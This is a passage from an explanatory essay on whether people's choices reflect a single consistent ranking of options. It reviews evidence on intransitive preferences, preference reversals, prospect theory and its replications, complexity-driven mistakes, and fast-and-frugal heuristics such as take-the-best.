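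In the model with one ranking plus noise, every departure from the person's usual choice is a mistake. In a mixture of rankings, however, a departure can be exactly what the person wants at that moment, as when Jim's adviser chooses the library on a Wednesday. She has several rankings of places but a single objective, to walk as little as possible. An observer could fit all her choices with one ranking by describing the options by distance, but would need to know her timetable as well as which places she chose.

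The distinction depends on what one assumes about the noise. If the noise can be correlated across options, a random utility model can reproduce any mixture. Conversely, someone with only one ranking can violate the triangle inequality by making mistakes. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) describes a person who always ranks three options in the order x, y, z but picks the wrong one 5% of the time between x and y, 5% between y and z, and 25% between x and z. This violates the inequality because 0.95 + 0.95 − 0.75 = 1.15, which is more than 1. The second adviser could likewise rank the places A, B, C and make mistakes 10%, 10% and 30% of the time. It would be odd to make the most mistakes when comparing the best option with the worst, but the triangle inequality alone does not rule it out.

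### Going back over the data

Regenwetter and colleagues tested Tversky's eight students against the triangle inequality. Six were outside the limits, but the researchers counted only student 3's violation as significant, with another student's borderline (p = 0.05). They also examined 107 data sets from other studies that pooled choices across people. Twelve were outside the limits, four of them significantly, and four is about as many as chance would produce. Pooled data are weak evidence about individuals, however, because a few people with cycles can go unnoticed among many people with different consistent rankings.

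The team repeated the experiment with 18 students they had not preselected, again with 20 choices per pair. They used Tversky's gambles with payoffs raised to modern values, a second set of cash gambles with equal expected values, and a set with prizes such as film rentals. One student significantly violated the triangle inequality in both cash sets (p < 0.01 in each), and nobody did in the third set. Regenwetter and colleagues point out that two violations are fewer than one would expect by chance, but chance is a less convincing explanation for a student who had both, with such low p-values.

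Satisfying the triangle inequality doesn't prove that a person's preferences are transitive. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, but makes a mistake on a third of their choices. They choose A over B, B over C, and C over A two-thirds of the time each, just as Jim's adviser does. So we can't tell from these percentages alone whether a person switches among three rankings or has no ranking at all.

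Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) replied in *Violations of transitive preference* with a reanalysis of Tversky's gamble experiment and four later versions of it. Iverson and Falmagne had reported in 1985 that Tversky's significance test was invalid, and that only one of his eight students significantly violated weak stochastic transitivity. Using more accurate methods, Ranyard and colleagues found that three did.

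The five experiments had 116 participants, including 26 whom the original researchers had screened out and for whom there are no data. In 35% of the 116, Ranyard and colleagues found strong support for a model that violates weak stochastic transitivity, and in 23% they found it for a model that violates the triangle inequality. They compared both models with a baseline that puts no restrictions on the choices. The results were weakest in the experiment by Regenwetter's team, where 4 of the 18 students showed strong support for the first model and 1 for the second.

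Cycles were also fairly predictable. In four of the experiments, the researchers could use a pretest or a separate set of choices to predict who would violate weak stochastic transitivity. The data strongly supported a violation for 20 of the 29 people predicted to show one, but for only 5 of the 31 others with data. If cycles were just noise, one set of choices should not predict another so well.

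Student 3 is a particularly clear case, choosing a over d 60% of the time and d over e every time. Under any mixture of rankings, the student should have chosen a over e at least 60% of the time, but did so only 25% of the time. A single ranking with noise doesn't explain the choices either, because the student's majority choices form a cycle. A mixture of rankings combined with mistakes is harder to rule out. Butler and Pogrebna (2018) reported intransitive preferences using both conditions, and Birnbaum replied in 2020 and 2023 that such a combination could explain their data.

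### Cycles without ignoring anything

Even if some people's preferences run in a circle, they may not be using a lexicographic semiorder. Birnbaum tested three consequences of the rule that hold whichever attribute comes first and whatever the thresholds are.

If people compare options on the most important attribute first and stop when they find a decisive difference, no improvement on a less important attribute can outweigh that difference. Suppose someone looks first at the worst outcome, and for that reason prefers a 10% chance of $98 (otherwise $20) over an 11% chance of $100 (otherwise nothing). They should then also prefer a 10% chance of $22 (otherwise $20) over a 99% chance of $100 (otherwise nothing), because the worst outcomes still differ by $20.

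Another is that an attribute with the same value in both options should make no difference. Suppose someone chooses between a gamble that pays $55 or $20 and one that pays $95 or $5, with the same chance of the larger amount in each. Raising that chance from 10% to 90% should not change their choice if they compare one attribute at a time, but it may well change it if they weigh each payoff by its probability.

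The third consequence is that if neither of two small changes reverses a choice by itself, the two together should not reverse it either. Birnbaum found systematic violations of all three consequences. Most people combined attributes, few made choices that fitted any lexicographic semiorder, and very few showed the cycles predicted by the priority heuristic, a well-known version of the rule with fixed thresholds.

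This is strong evidence against lexicographic semiorders as a general account of risky choice, but people's preferences can form a cycle even when they consider every attribute. Tversky also proposed an additive difference model, in which a person judges the difference between two options on each attribute and adds up the advantages and disadvantages. If every judged difference is proportional to the real one, this is the same as giving each option a total score and comparing the totals, so the preferences are transitive. Tversky proved that with three or more attributes, transitivity is guaranteed only in this case.

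Suppose a student comparing the five gambles counts each 25-cent step in payoff as 2.5 points, but counts a difference of n steps in probability as n² points. Payoff outweighs probability by 2.5 to 1 for neighbouring gambles and by 5 to 4 for gambles two steps apart. Probability outweighs payoff by 9 to 7.5 at three steps and by 16 to 10 at four. The student therefore prefers a to b, b to c, c to d, and d to e, but e to a, despite using all the information in every choice.

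Ranyard and colleagues compared a threshold rule with a simple version of this model, in which the strength of preference for the higher payoff changes by the same amount with every step between the gambles. For student 1, the strength is s = 2.52 − 0.98 × steps, and the predicted share of choices for the higher payoff is eˢ/(1 + eˢ). The threshold rule predicts one share for gambles that are close together and another for gambles that are far apart.

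| Steps between gambles | Student 1's choices of the higher payoff | Threshold rule | Weighing differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | 74% | 82% |
| 2 | 65% | 74% | 64% |
| 3 | 43% | 33% | 40% |
| 4 | 15% | 33% | 20% |

Student 4's choices shifted gradually, which fits weighing better than it fits the sudden switch of a threshold rule. This was the usual result. Weighing was clearly the better explanation for about 20% of all participants, and the threshold rule for only two. The student may therefore have been simplifying when describing the choices as going by payoff or by probability.

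Birnbaum found that most people's judgements of payoffs depended on the probabilities, which an additive difference model does not allow because it treats each difference separately. The model may work for Tversky's gambles, which have only one prize each, without being a good account of risky choice more widely.

### How long the choices took

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues tried to distinguish cyclic preferences from noise by looking at response times as well as choices. Their method relies on two common findings in psychology: people make easy choices faster and with fewer mistakes. If noise caused a cycle, at least one of the choices in it should have been between options the person valued almost equally, and therefore slow.

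Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied this idea to two existing data sets. In one, from Davis-Stober, Brown and Cavagnaro (2015), 60 people each made 960 choices between lotteries. In the other, from Kalenscher and colleagues (2010), 30 people in a brain scanner made 20 choices between each pair of five lotteries. They counted a choice as fast if the person's average time for that pair was below their overall median. Every choice was fast in 54.38% of the violations of weak stochastic transitivity in the first data set, and in 90.25% of those in the second.

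They also developed a stricter test that doesn't need a cut-off between fast and slow choices. It counts a person as preferring x to y if, for every deadline, they choose x within that time at least as often as y. Mistakes should tend to be slow, so an option that is ahead at every deadline is probably not ahead by mistake.

One participant chose a 41% chance of $400 over a 38% chance of $425 in 65% of trials, the $425 lottery over a 35% chance of $450 in 90%, and the $450 lottery over the $400 one in 60%. In each pair, the lottery chosen more often overall was also chosen more often at every deadline, so this qualifies as a real cycle under the test. Another participant had a cycle with similar percentages, but the test was inconclusive because in one pair the lottery chosen more often overall did not lead at every deadline.

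Among the cycles of options for which the test could determine every preference, an average of 19.24% were intransitive in the first data set and 13.83% in the second. The test confirmed about a fifth of the violations of weak stochastic transitivity in the first data set and two-fifths in the second, and was inconclusive for the rest.

These percentages count cycles rather than unusual preferences, and one unusual preference can create many cycles. Regenwetter and colleagues give the example of someone who, with one exception, prefers higher numbers to lower ones among the whole numbers from 0 to 101. Preferring 0 to 2 creates one cycle, while preferring 0 to 101 creates 100.

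Alós-Ferrer and colleagues say that no model with transitive preferences and noise can explain the cycles they confirmed, even if the preferences vary from one choice to the next. To reach this conclusion, they assume that stronger preferences lead to faster choices.

The example of Jim's adviser shows why the assumption matters. She chooses the library over the alumni centre only on Wednesdays, when the library is the nearest of the three places and the alumni centre the furthest. If large differences in distance make her choose faster, this minority choice is her quickest, and the test correctly does not report a cycle. But if distance doesn't affect how long she takes, the majority choice is ahead at every deadline in all three pairs, and the test reports a cycle even though she follows a consistent ranking each day.

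Good evidence links the speed of a decision to strength of preference in many kinds of choice, but the link is less certain for people who use rules of thumb. Someone using a lexicographic semiorder may choose quickly when the first attribute decides the choice and slowly when they have to compare options on the next one, however much they care about the outcome.

### Which claim survives

The claim that no ranking fits an agent's choices still holds for some people, at least when the options are spaced to bring out cycles. The best evidence for it is Student 3's choices and the successful predictions of who would have a cycle. The response times also support it if speed reflects strength of preference. This evidence does not show that the claim holds for most people or most choices.

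Many other people's choices can be explained by one ranking with noise, or also fit several rankings that apply at different times. In the second case, we often cannot tell from the evidence whether the person has several rankings or a real cycle with many mistakes. The experiments also do not establish that people with cyclic preferences represent no objective. Comparing two options by their differences on each attribute requires no overall score for either, but a model based on such comparisons can fit someone's choices without describing how they made them.

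The way options are presented seems to affect whether people's preferences form a cycle. Tversky argued that if political candidates each present all their views in turn, voters are more likely to form an overall judgement of each one. If the candidates debate one issue at a time, voters are more likely to compare them issue by issue, which can lead to a cycle.

*Within-alternative processing supports transitivity of preferences in multiattribute choice* (2026) reports three experiments on whether people's choices are transitive, using the statistical method that Regenwetter's team recommended. Some people violated transitivity, but choices were transitive much more often when the display made it easier to combine the attributes of each option.

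## Preferences that change with the question

The wording of a question and the form of the answer may affect what someone prefers, just as the layout of a display can affect whether their preferences run in a circle. Gamblers in a Las Vegas casino chose one bet over another, then put a higher price on the bet they had turned down. The best-known research on such effects is the heuristics-and-biases programme, which Tversky began with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman around 1970. However, much of that programme concerns mistaken beliefs, and a person with mistaken beliefs can still have a single objective.

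### Errors about facts

In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Tversky and Kahneman described three rules of thumb that people use to judge probabilities and quantities. They thought the rules were generally useful, but found that each leads to predictable errors.

Representativeness means judging how likely something is to belong to a category by how much it resembles a typical member. Participants in one experiment read personality sketches, supposedly of people picked at random from a group of 100 engineers and lawyers. Some participants were told that the group had 70 engineers, and others that it had 30. One sketch gave no clue to the man's profession, so the chance that he was an engineer should have been 70% for the first group and 30% for the second. Participants put it at 50% in both cases. Without a sketch, they gave the right figures.

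Availability means judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. People can think of words that begin with "r" more easily than words with "r" as their third letter, so they tend to think the first kind is more common, when it is rarer.

Anchoring means starting from some number and adjusting it too little. Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and then asked participants what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median answer was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65.

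These errors are all compatible with having a single objective, because the rules distort the probabilities in an expected-utility calculation, not the utilities. Somebody who takes a bad bet on Dick's profession wants to win money as much as anyone else does, and would probably bet differently after thinking about the proportions. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer disputes that many of these judgements are errors, but on either view the judgements concern what people believe.

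An anchor can also influence a judgement that has no correct answer, such as how much a gamble is worth to its owner.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic suspected that people price a gamble by starting from the most they could win and adjusting downwards, but not far enough. This would inflate the price of bets with large prizes. People who choose between two bets have no such starting point, so they may pay more attention to the chances of winning.

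In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) paired bets with nearly the same expected value. In one pair, the safer bet, or P bet, gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The other, the $ bet, gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Someone with a single ranking of bets and sums of money should put a higher price on the bet they would choose, because their price for a bet is the sum they like exactly as much as that bet.

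Of 173 students, 127 asked for more money to sell the $ bet every time they had earlier chosen the P bet over it. Students rated the strength of their preference for the P bet on a four-point scale, and their ratings were just as high when they reversed that preference as when they didn't, so they weren't simply indifferent between the two. However, these gambles were imaginary, and students may not think hard about imaginary money.

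In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972) describe the follow-up, which they ran on the balcony of the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas with a professional dealer, a computer screen and a roulette wheel. They analysed 53 complete games by 44 people, including seven who worked as dealers. Players bought their chips with their own money. Nobody played for more than 25 cents a chip, but the largest loss was $82.75.

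Players first chose one bet from each of ten favourable pairs and ten unfavourable ones. A typical favourable P bet offered a 10 in 12 chance of winning 9 chips and a 2 in 12 chance of losing 3. The matching $ bet offered a 3 in 12 chance of winning 91 chips and a 9 in 12 chance of losing 21. Both were worth 7 chips on average.

The player then priced the same 40 bets one at a time. The player owned each bet and named the smallest number of chips for which they would sell it. A spin of the roulette wheel determined the dealer's offer. If the offer was at least as high as the player's price, the dealer bought the bet for the amount offered, and otherwise the player had to play it. Under this procedure, which Becker, DeGroot and Marschak devised in 1964, a player does best by naming their true minimum, because the stated price affects whether a sale takes place but not how much the dealer pays.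 A player who values a bet at 7 chips and asks for 10 will miss the chance to sell it for 8 or 9.

Players chose the favourable P bet over the $ bet 229 times, and in 185 of those cases (81%) they later put a higher price on the $ bet. Of the 255 times they chose the $ bet, they put a higher price on the P bet only 25 times (10%).

The unfavourable bets help to rule out the possibility that players asked too much for the $ bets because they thought it was good bargaining or because they wanted to keep gambling. If people price a bad bet by starting from the most they could lose, they should be willing to pay too much to get rid of a $ bet, which has the larger loss. Consistent with this, players preferred the unfavourable $ bet 112 times, and in 85 of those cases they later priced it below the P bet. This evidence is less complete, because the analysis left out 182 of 530 pairs, mostly those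 where players had put a positive price on one bet and a negative price on the other.

Economists were sceptical of the effect. David Grether and Charles Plott set out to show in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979) that it had no relevance to economics. They expected it to vanish, or at least shrink, with stronger incentives and tighter controls, but it persisted. Collins and James (2015) note that a later experiment by Cox and Grether (1996) made reversals less common. In some experiments with repetition and feedback, the remaining reversals were about equally common in both directions, so experience may teach people to give more consistent answers.

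Reversals could also come from cyclic preferences of the kind Tversky studied. Somebody might prefer the $ bet to a certain $5, a certain $5 to the P bet, and the P bet to the $ bet. Loomes and Pogrebna (2015) point out in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?* that this person would price the $ bet above $5 and the P bet below $5 without making any mistake. But Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990) concluded in *The causes of preference reversal* that most reversals occur because people give payoffs more weight when pricing than when choosing, and they attributed perhaps 5% to 10% of the effect to cycles.

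### Prospect theory and the effect of wording

In the casino, the form of the answer changed from a choice to a price. Framing effects occur when the form of the answer stays the same and only the description of the options changes. Kahneman and Tversky explained these effects with prospect theory, which they published in 1979 and revised in 1992. It replaces both parts of an expected-utility calculation.

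Prospect theory assigns value to gains and losses from a reference point, usually the status quo, rather than to a person's total wealth. In the 1992 version, a gain of x has the value x^0.88, and a loss of x has the value −2.25 × x^0.88. The exponent makes each additional dollar matter slightly less than the one before. The factor of 2.25 makes losses count for more than equal gains, which is called loss aversion.

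The other part is a weighting function, which replaces each probability p with a decision weight. For simple gambles that pay a gain or nothing, the weight is

w(p) = p^0.61 / (p^0.61 + (1 − p)^0.61)^(1/0.61).

A probability of 10% gets a weight of 0.19, and a probability of 90% gets only 0.71. To someone with these typical numbers, a 10% chance of $25 is worth about $3.70, more than its average payoff of $2.50. A 90% chance of $25 is worth about $17, less than its average of $22.50. The reverse happens with losses, so people take risks to avoid a likely loss but pay too much to avoid an unlikely one. Tversky and Kahneman called this the fourfold pattern.

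Tversky and Kahneman's best-known framing example, from 1981, concerns a disease that is expected to kill 600 people. One group of participants could save 200 people for certain, or take a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose to save 200 for certain. Another group could let 400 people die for certain, or take a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. In that group, 78% took the gamble, although their options were the same as the first group's.

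The curved value function produces this switch even without the decision weights. Saving 200 people has a value of 200^0.88, or about 106. Saving 600 has a value of about 278, and a one-third chance of that is worth about 93, so the certain option has the higher value. In the version about deaths, losing 400 people counts as a loss of about 195 and losing 600 as a loss of about 278. A two-thirds chance of losing 600 counts as about 186, which is less than 195, so the gamble is the better option. Loss aversion makes no difference here because it multiplies both losses by 2.25. The exponent and the 2.25 come from choices about money, so applying them to lives is only an illustration.

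For any fixed reference point, prospect theory scores every gamble and so ranks them. The wording of the question changes the reference point, so the participants' answers fit one ranking when the question is about saving people and another when it is about deaths. An observer could restore a single ranking by treating "200 people saved" and "400 people dead" as different options, like steak in a good restaurant and steak in a doubtful one. But this would require the people in the disease problem to care about the words themselves, whereas the diner had learned something about the steak from the longer menu.

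### Which of these effects replicate

Many famous findings in psychology have failed to replicate, so it matters how well these have held up. IPS News' *The science behind human irrationality just passed a huge test* (2020) explains that the many studies building on prospect theory were not reassuring enough, because small experiments give erratic results and journals tend to publish the positive ones. A whole literature can therefore appear to confirm an effect that isn't there.

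*Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* (Ruggeri and colleagues, 2020) repeated the original 1979 choices with 4,098 people in 19 countries. The results replicated for 94% of items and 12 of 13 theoretical contrasts, though many effects were smaller than in 1979. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein and colleagues, 2014) tested 13 effects with more than 6,000 people. Anchoring replicated strongly, and the effect in the disease problem replicated at roughly half its original size. Two experiments failed to replicate, both on whether subtle cues, such as a picture of a flag, change people's attitudes.

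Another worry about the disease problem is that participants might take "200 people will be saved" to mean "at least 200", because it does not mention the other 400. But DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, found a framing effect even when the descriptions had no such gaps.

Loss aversion also has good support as a description of behaviour. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found an average loss-aversion coefficient of 1.96, which means that losses weigh about twice as much as equal gains. Ignoring the slight curve in the value function, a typical person would accept a coin toss that risked a $10 loss only if the possible gain was at least about $20.

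The record for decoy effects is more mixed. A decoy is an option that hardly anyone wants but that makes another option more popular, usually because the decoy is clearly worse. In Osborne and Rubinstein's experiment, camera C was a decoy that raised camera B's share. That rise is harder to explain than one person's violation of menu consistency. In a mixture of rankings, every ranking that puts B above both A and C also puts B above A, so adding C can't make people more likely to choose B. A random utility model can't produce the increase either if adding C leaves the scores and noise for A and B unchanged.

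In *The Limits of Attraction*, Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) found that decoys worked when the options were lists of numbers, like the camera's rating and megapixels, but rarely when people could see or taste the products. A decoy may help people who don't know how much a megapixel is worth but do little for people who can tell which drink they like, so the decoy effect is weak evidence about familiar choices.

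### The argument that people construct their preferences

Many psychologists, including Lichtenstein and Slovic, concluded that people often construct a preference while answering a question instead of looking it up in a stored ranking.

- If people had a stored ranking and simply reported it, they would put two options in the same order whichever way someone asked, apart from random mistakes.
- People put the same options in different orders, and the differences mostly go in one direction.
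- The direction depends on features of the question, such as whether the answer is in money.
- False beliefs, carelessness and weak incentives don't account for the differences.

The casino results support the claim that the differences go in one direction. Another of the 1971 experiments, with 49 pairs of bets, provides evidence that features of the question matter. When the $ bet had the larger possible loss, students were more likely to choose the P bet, but their bids did not change. Raising the $ bet's prize relative to the P bet's tended to raise its relative price, but did not affect which bet students chose. They seem to have used the same information differently when choosing and when bidding.

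People whose preferences change with the question could still have a stored ranking that they report badly. In 1972 Lichtenstein and Slovic wrote that the effort of combining different kinds of information can lead people to use strategies that "do an injustice to" their "underlying system of values". If so, people do have a ranking, and the strategies distort it. We can't tell from preference reversals whether people are distorting a stored ranking or making up a preference on the spot, because their answers would depend on the question in both cases.

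The argument is therefore much stronger against the idea that any careful answer reveals a person's objective than against the idea that they have one. It is also stronger for options that most people have had no reason to value, such as a three-in-twelve chance of 91 chips, than for familiar ones.

### One ranking, reported with noise

The simplest version of the idea that people have stable preferences but make random mistakes when reporting them does not fit the casino figures well. Players put a higher price on the P bet in 14% of the favourable pairs. Random mistakes push such a percentage towards 50%, so if each player had a single ranking, they really preferred the P bet in at most 14% of the pairs. Yet they chose it in 47%. To do so by mistake, they would have had to pick the wrong bet about 46% of the time, almost as often as if they had tossed a coin.

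People don't seem to be choosing at random. In the third of the 1971 experiments, 14 students played for real money. They made each choice three times, with a reminder of their earlier answers before the last one, and stated each price three times. In the final answers, they put a higher price on the $ bet 56% of the time when they had chosen the P bet, and a higher price on the P bet 11% of the time when they had chosen the $ bet.

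However, noise can also be skewed in one direction. MacCrimmon and Smith suggested in 1986 that people who are unsure what a bet is worth may name any price that isn't obviously wrong. Their guesses can go much higher for a bet that pays up to $16 than for one that pays at most $4, because a bet can't be worth more than its largest payoff.

Loomes and Pogrebna show that noise can also make consistent preferences look cyclic. Suppose a person is equally likely to choose the $ bet or the P bet, and chooses each over the same sum of money half the time. If the sum is made somewhat larger, they still choose the $ bet over it 27% of the time, but the P bet only 7% of the time, because they are less certain about the $ bet. The chance that they choose the $ bet over the money, the money over the P bet, and the P bet over the $ bet is 0.27 × 0.93 × 0.5, or about 13%. The chance of the opposite cycle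 is 0.5 × 0.07 × 0.73, or about 3%. In a sample of 100 such people, a researcher using a standard test could mistake this difference for evidence of intransitive preferences.

In two experiments, Loomes and Pogrebna avoided this problem by offering people repeated choices between each bet and various sums of money. They took the value of a bet to be the sum that a person chose over the bet half the time. With values measured this way, reversals largely disappeared, and the few that remained were small. But when the same people stated their prices directly, the usual pattern of reversals was fully present.

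This is good evidence that many people have fairly stable preferences among such bets when they express them through choices, but not that random error is the only thing distorting their reports of those preferences. Random error explains most of the inconsistency among choices. It doesn't explain why people find the $ bet so much more attractive when they are asked to price it.

### Mistakes caused by complexity

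People might misprice a gamble because gambles are hard to evaluate. The economist Ryan Oprea has extended this idea to the main evidence for prospect theory. In *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* (2024), he removed the risk from lotteries to test whether people's odd valuations of them reflect attitudes to risk.

Participants saw a set of 100 boxes, such as 90 that contained $25 and 10 that contained nothing. The lottery version paid the contents of one random box. The "mirror" version paid the total in all the boxes divided by 100, which in this example is $22.50 for certain. Participants chose between the boxes and a rising series of plain dollar amounts, and their valuation was the amount at which they switched to the plain amount. Someone who dislikes risk might reasonably value the lottery at $17, but anyone who wants more money and values the mirror at $17 is making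 a mistake.

In the main experiment, 184 people valued both lotteries and mirrors. The fourfold pattern was about 97% as strong in the mirrors as in the lotteries. Something like loss aversion also appeared in the mirrors, at about 80% of its strength in the lotteries. For example, a mirror with a $14 gain in half its boxes and a $10 loss in the other half pays $2 for certain, but people often turned down such offers in favour of nothing. People whose valuations deviated more from the average payoff in lotteries also tended to deviate more in mirrors, with a correlation of 0.68.

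Oprea concluded that much of the behaviour behind prospect theory consists of mistakes. If so, people who behave this way could still have an ordinary objective, such as getting more money. But another result better fits the constructed-preference argument. When participants stated a price instead of working through a list of choices, their valuations changed about four times as much as when Oprea removed the risk.

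The critics mainly object that participants didn't understand the mirrors. Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment*, reanalysed the data and found that 75% of participants made at least one error on the comprehension questions. Among the other 25%, the median valuation of a mirror was its true value, while the median valuations of lotteries followed prospect theory.

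Uri Simonsohn reports on the research-methods blog Data Colada that 21% of participants in Oprea's experiments gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance, compared with about 3% in earlier studies. Confused answers can also look like the fourfold pattern, because someone who picks a random amount between $0 and $25 will usually overvalue a 10% chance of $25 and undervalue a 90% chance. The same carelessness would affect answers about both lotteries and mirrors, which could explain part of the correlation between them.

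Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answered that the questions were meant to train people, and that error rates fell sharply as they received feedback. Even among participants with no errors, the average valuation of mirrors deviated from the true value in the direction prospect theory predicts, as did about three-quarters of all deviations. The correlation between lotteries and mirrors also remained. The medians and the means are both correct, because more than half of the careful participants typically valued a mirror correctly, and those who didn't tended to err in the same direction.

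Oprea's reply shows that confusion on the training questions can't account for all the mistakes with mirrors, but it doesn't show that the same mistakes explain how people value lotteries. The most informative evidence on that comes from *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026), which reports several experiments with more than 4,000 people in total. The experiments studied aversion to small risks and the common ratio effect, in which people prefer a safer option to a riskier one but switch when the chances of winning shrink by the same factor in both. Marianne would show this effect if she preferred a guaranteed pineapple to an even chance of bread or an apple, but chose the gamble once a coin toss decided whether she got her choice or just an apple.

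In one condition, the researchers tested participants' understanding of the options before each choice. Participants took the safer option in 74% of the risky choices used to measure risk aversion, whereas they would have taken it in 50% if they had maximised their average winnings. In the riskless versions, they took the corresponding option only 55% of the time, or 53% when they had recognised that there was no risk. The common ratio effect also nearly disappeared in riskless choices that participants had understood, but remained strong in the risky ones. In a separate experiment, the researchers prominently reminded participants that the riskless tasks involved no risk, and the results for risk aversion were similar.

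These results weaken the case that complexity causes people's aversion to small risks, though they test only part of the pattern that Oprea studied. Bernheim and colleagues also found that comprehension checks miss many choices that people could improve, so some risky choices may still be mistakes. But if the common ratio effect reflects a real preference, that preference violates the independence axiom, so no expected-utility function can describe it.

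Explaining inconsistency as a mistake works best when there is an independent standard for the right answer. A mirror has one, since participants presumably want more money. A preference reversal arguably has one too, if a gambler's repeated choices are consistent and only the stated prices conflict with them. The disease problem has no such standard. People make a choice under both frames, and the arithmetic is easy, so we can't decide which frame should count by pointing out that people sometimes struggle with complex options.

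## Ecological rationality: when a simple rule beats a full calculation

Gigerenzer and his colleagues tested whether people lose accuracy by following rules of thumb. They used questions whose answers can be checked against population counts, such as which of two cities has more inhabitants, and asked how often a rule gives the right answer in the environment where people use it. They call a good fit between a rule and its environment ecological rationality.

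In their view, the mind has an adaptive toolbox, a collection of rules that each suit some tasks and not others. Each rule specifies what information to look for, when to stop looking and how to decide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists twelve rules from this research, including satisficing. An investor can follow a simple rule by dividing money equally among all the options, and a fielder can catch a ball by running at a speed that keeps the angle of their gaze constant. The pilots who landed an airliner on the Hudson River deliberately used the gaze rule to work out that they could not reach a runway.

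### Take-the-best

Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, set out the best-known of these rules, take-the-best. It predicts which of two options scores higher on something the person doesn't know, such as population. It uses cues, which here are yes-or-no facts about the options. A cue's validity is the share of its predictions that are right, counting only pairs where one option has the cue and the other doesn't. Among the 83 German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, the city with a football team in the top league was larger in 87% of such pairs.

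Someone who has heard of only one of the two cities picks it, someone who has heard of neither guesses, and someone who has heard of both follows three rules.

- Search rule. Look up the cue with the highest validity, then the next highest, and so on.
- Stopping rule. Stop at the first cue that one city has and the other, as far as the person knows, does not.
- Decision rule. Pick the city that has this cue. If no cue separates the cities, guess.

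Here are three of the nine cues that Gigerenzer and Goldstein used, for three real cities.

| Cue | Validity | Essen | Bremen | Leipzig |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has been an exposition site | 91% | yes | no | yes |
| Has a top-league football team | 87% | no | yes | no |
| Is a state capital | 77% | no | yes | no |
| Population | | 627,000 | 551,000 | 511,000 |

Essen and Bremen differ on the first cue, so the person using take-the-best stops there and correctly picks Essen. Tallying, another rule in the toolbox, counts the cues in each city's favour and wrongly picks Bremen by two to one. But if the question is about Leipzig and Bremen, tallying correctly picks Bremen, while take-the-best picks Leipzig.

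Multiple regression, a standard statistical method, gives every cue a weight. The weights account for overlap between cues and bring the estimates as close as possible to the known populations. The method then adds up the weights for each city and picks the city with the higher estimate.

Gigerenzer and Goldstein tried these methods on all 3,403 pairs of cities, using simulated people who recognised different numbers of cities and knew different amounts about them. Take-the-best was right 65.8% of the time on average, regression 65.7% and tallying 65.6%. Take-the-best looked up only 5.9 of a possible 20 pieces of information per pair.

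Some of this accuracy came from ignorance. In a survey of 26 University of Chicago students, the German cities they recognised were larger than the ones they didn't in about 80% of comparisons. Suppose someone recognises half of the 83 cities and knows nothing else about them. About half of all pairs contain exactly one city they recognise, and choosing that city is right about 80% of the time. They guess on the other pairs and get 50% right, so they score about 65% overall. If they then learned only the names of the remaining cities, they would have to guess every time, and their score would fall to 50%.

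The contest was close to a tie, and it did not test prediction because the regression weights were fitted to the same cities that were then compared.

### Fitting known cases and predicting new ones

*One-Reason Decision Making* (Gigerenzer, Martignon and colleagues, 2008) describes a harder test, published by Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein in 1999. It used 20 datasets, each with 11 to 395 objects and 3 to 19 cues, to predict such things as house prices, professors' salaries, rainfall, obesity at age 18 and drop-out rates in Chicago high schools. Each method learned from a random half of the objects and then had to compare pairs of objects from the other half.

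Regression was the most accurate method on the cases it had learned from. On new cases, take-the-best was more accurate on average than both regression and tallying, although it looked up fewer than a third of the cues. A rule called Minimalist, which works like take-the-best but looks up cues in random order, was not much less accurate than the two methods that use every cue.

In a later comparison on the same 20 problems, Martignon and Laskey found that a Bayesian network, a statistical model that estimates which cues depend on each other, predicted new cases better than take-the-best, by an average of up to three percentage points. The network took days of computing time.

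Regression lost its lead on new cases because it had overfitted the old ones. Brighton and Gigerenzer (2012), in *Homo heuristicus and the Bias–Variance Dilemma*, use a standard result from statistics to explain why this favours simple rules. Suppose a method learns from a random sample and then makes a prediction ŷ for a new case whose actual outcome is y. If r is the true average outcome for cases like this one, the expected squared error is

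E[(y − ŷ)²] = (E[ŷ] − r)² + Var(ŷ) + σ².

The first term is the square of the bias, which is how far the method's average prediction, over many possible samples, would be from the truth. The variance, Var(ŷ), measures how much the predictions would change from one sample to another. The last term is noise in the outcome, which no method can remove.

Suppose a cue adds 1.2 units to an outcome. A crude rule that always assumes it adds 1 unit has a squared bias of 0.04 and no variance. A method that estimates the effect from n cases might have no bias and a variance of 1/n. The crude rule is better with 10 cases, when the estimate's variance is 0.1, but the estimate is better with 100 cases, when its variance is 0.01. The two methods are equally good at 25 cases.

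The formula applies to squared errors, whereas an answer about two cities is either right or wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that for such answers, bias and variance combine by multiplication instead of addition. The formula therefore shows why a biased rule can win, but it doesn't predict the scores in these contests.

Two results support the explanation. In *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, Parpart, Jones and Love (2018) returned to the house-price data and found that take-the-best predicted better than regression after both had learned from 20 comparisons between houses, but worse after 100. Martignon and Hoffrage tested every possible order in which take-the-best could look up the nine city cues and picked the one that worked best on half of the cities. On the other half, that order was less accurate than ranking the cues by validity.

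### When ignoring information costs accuracy

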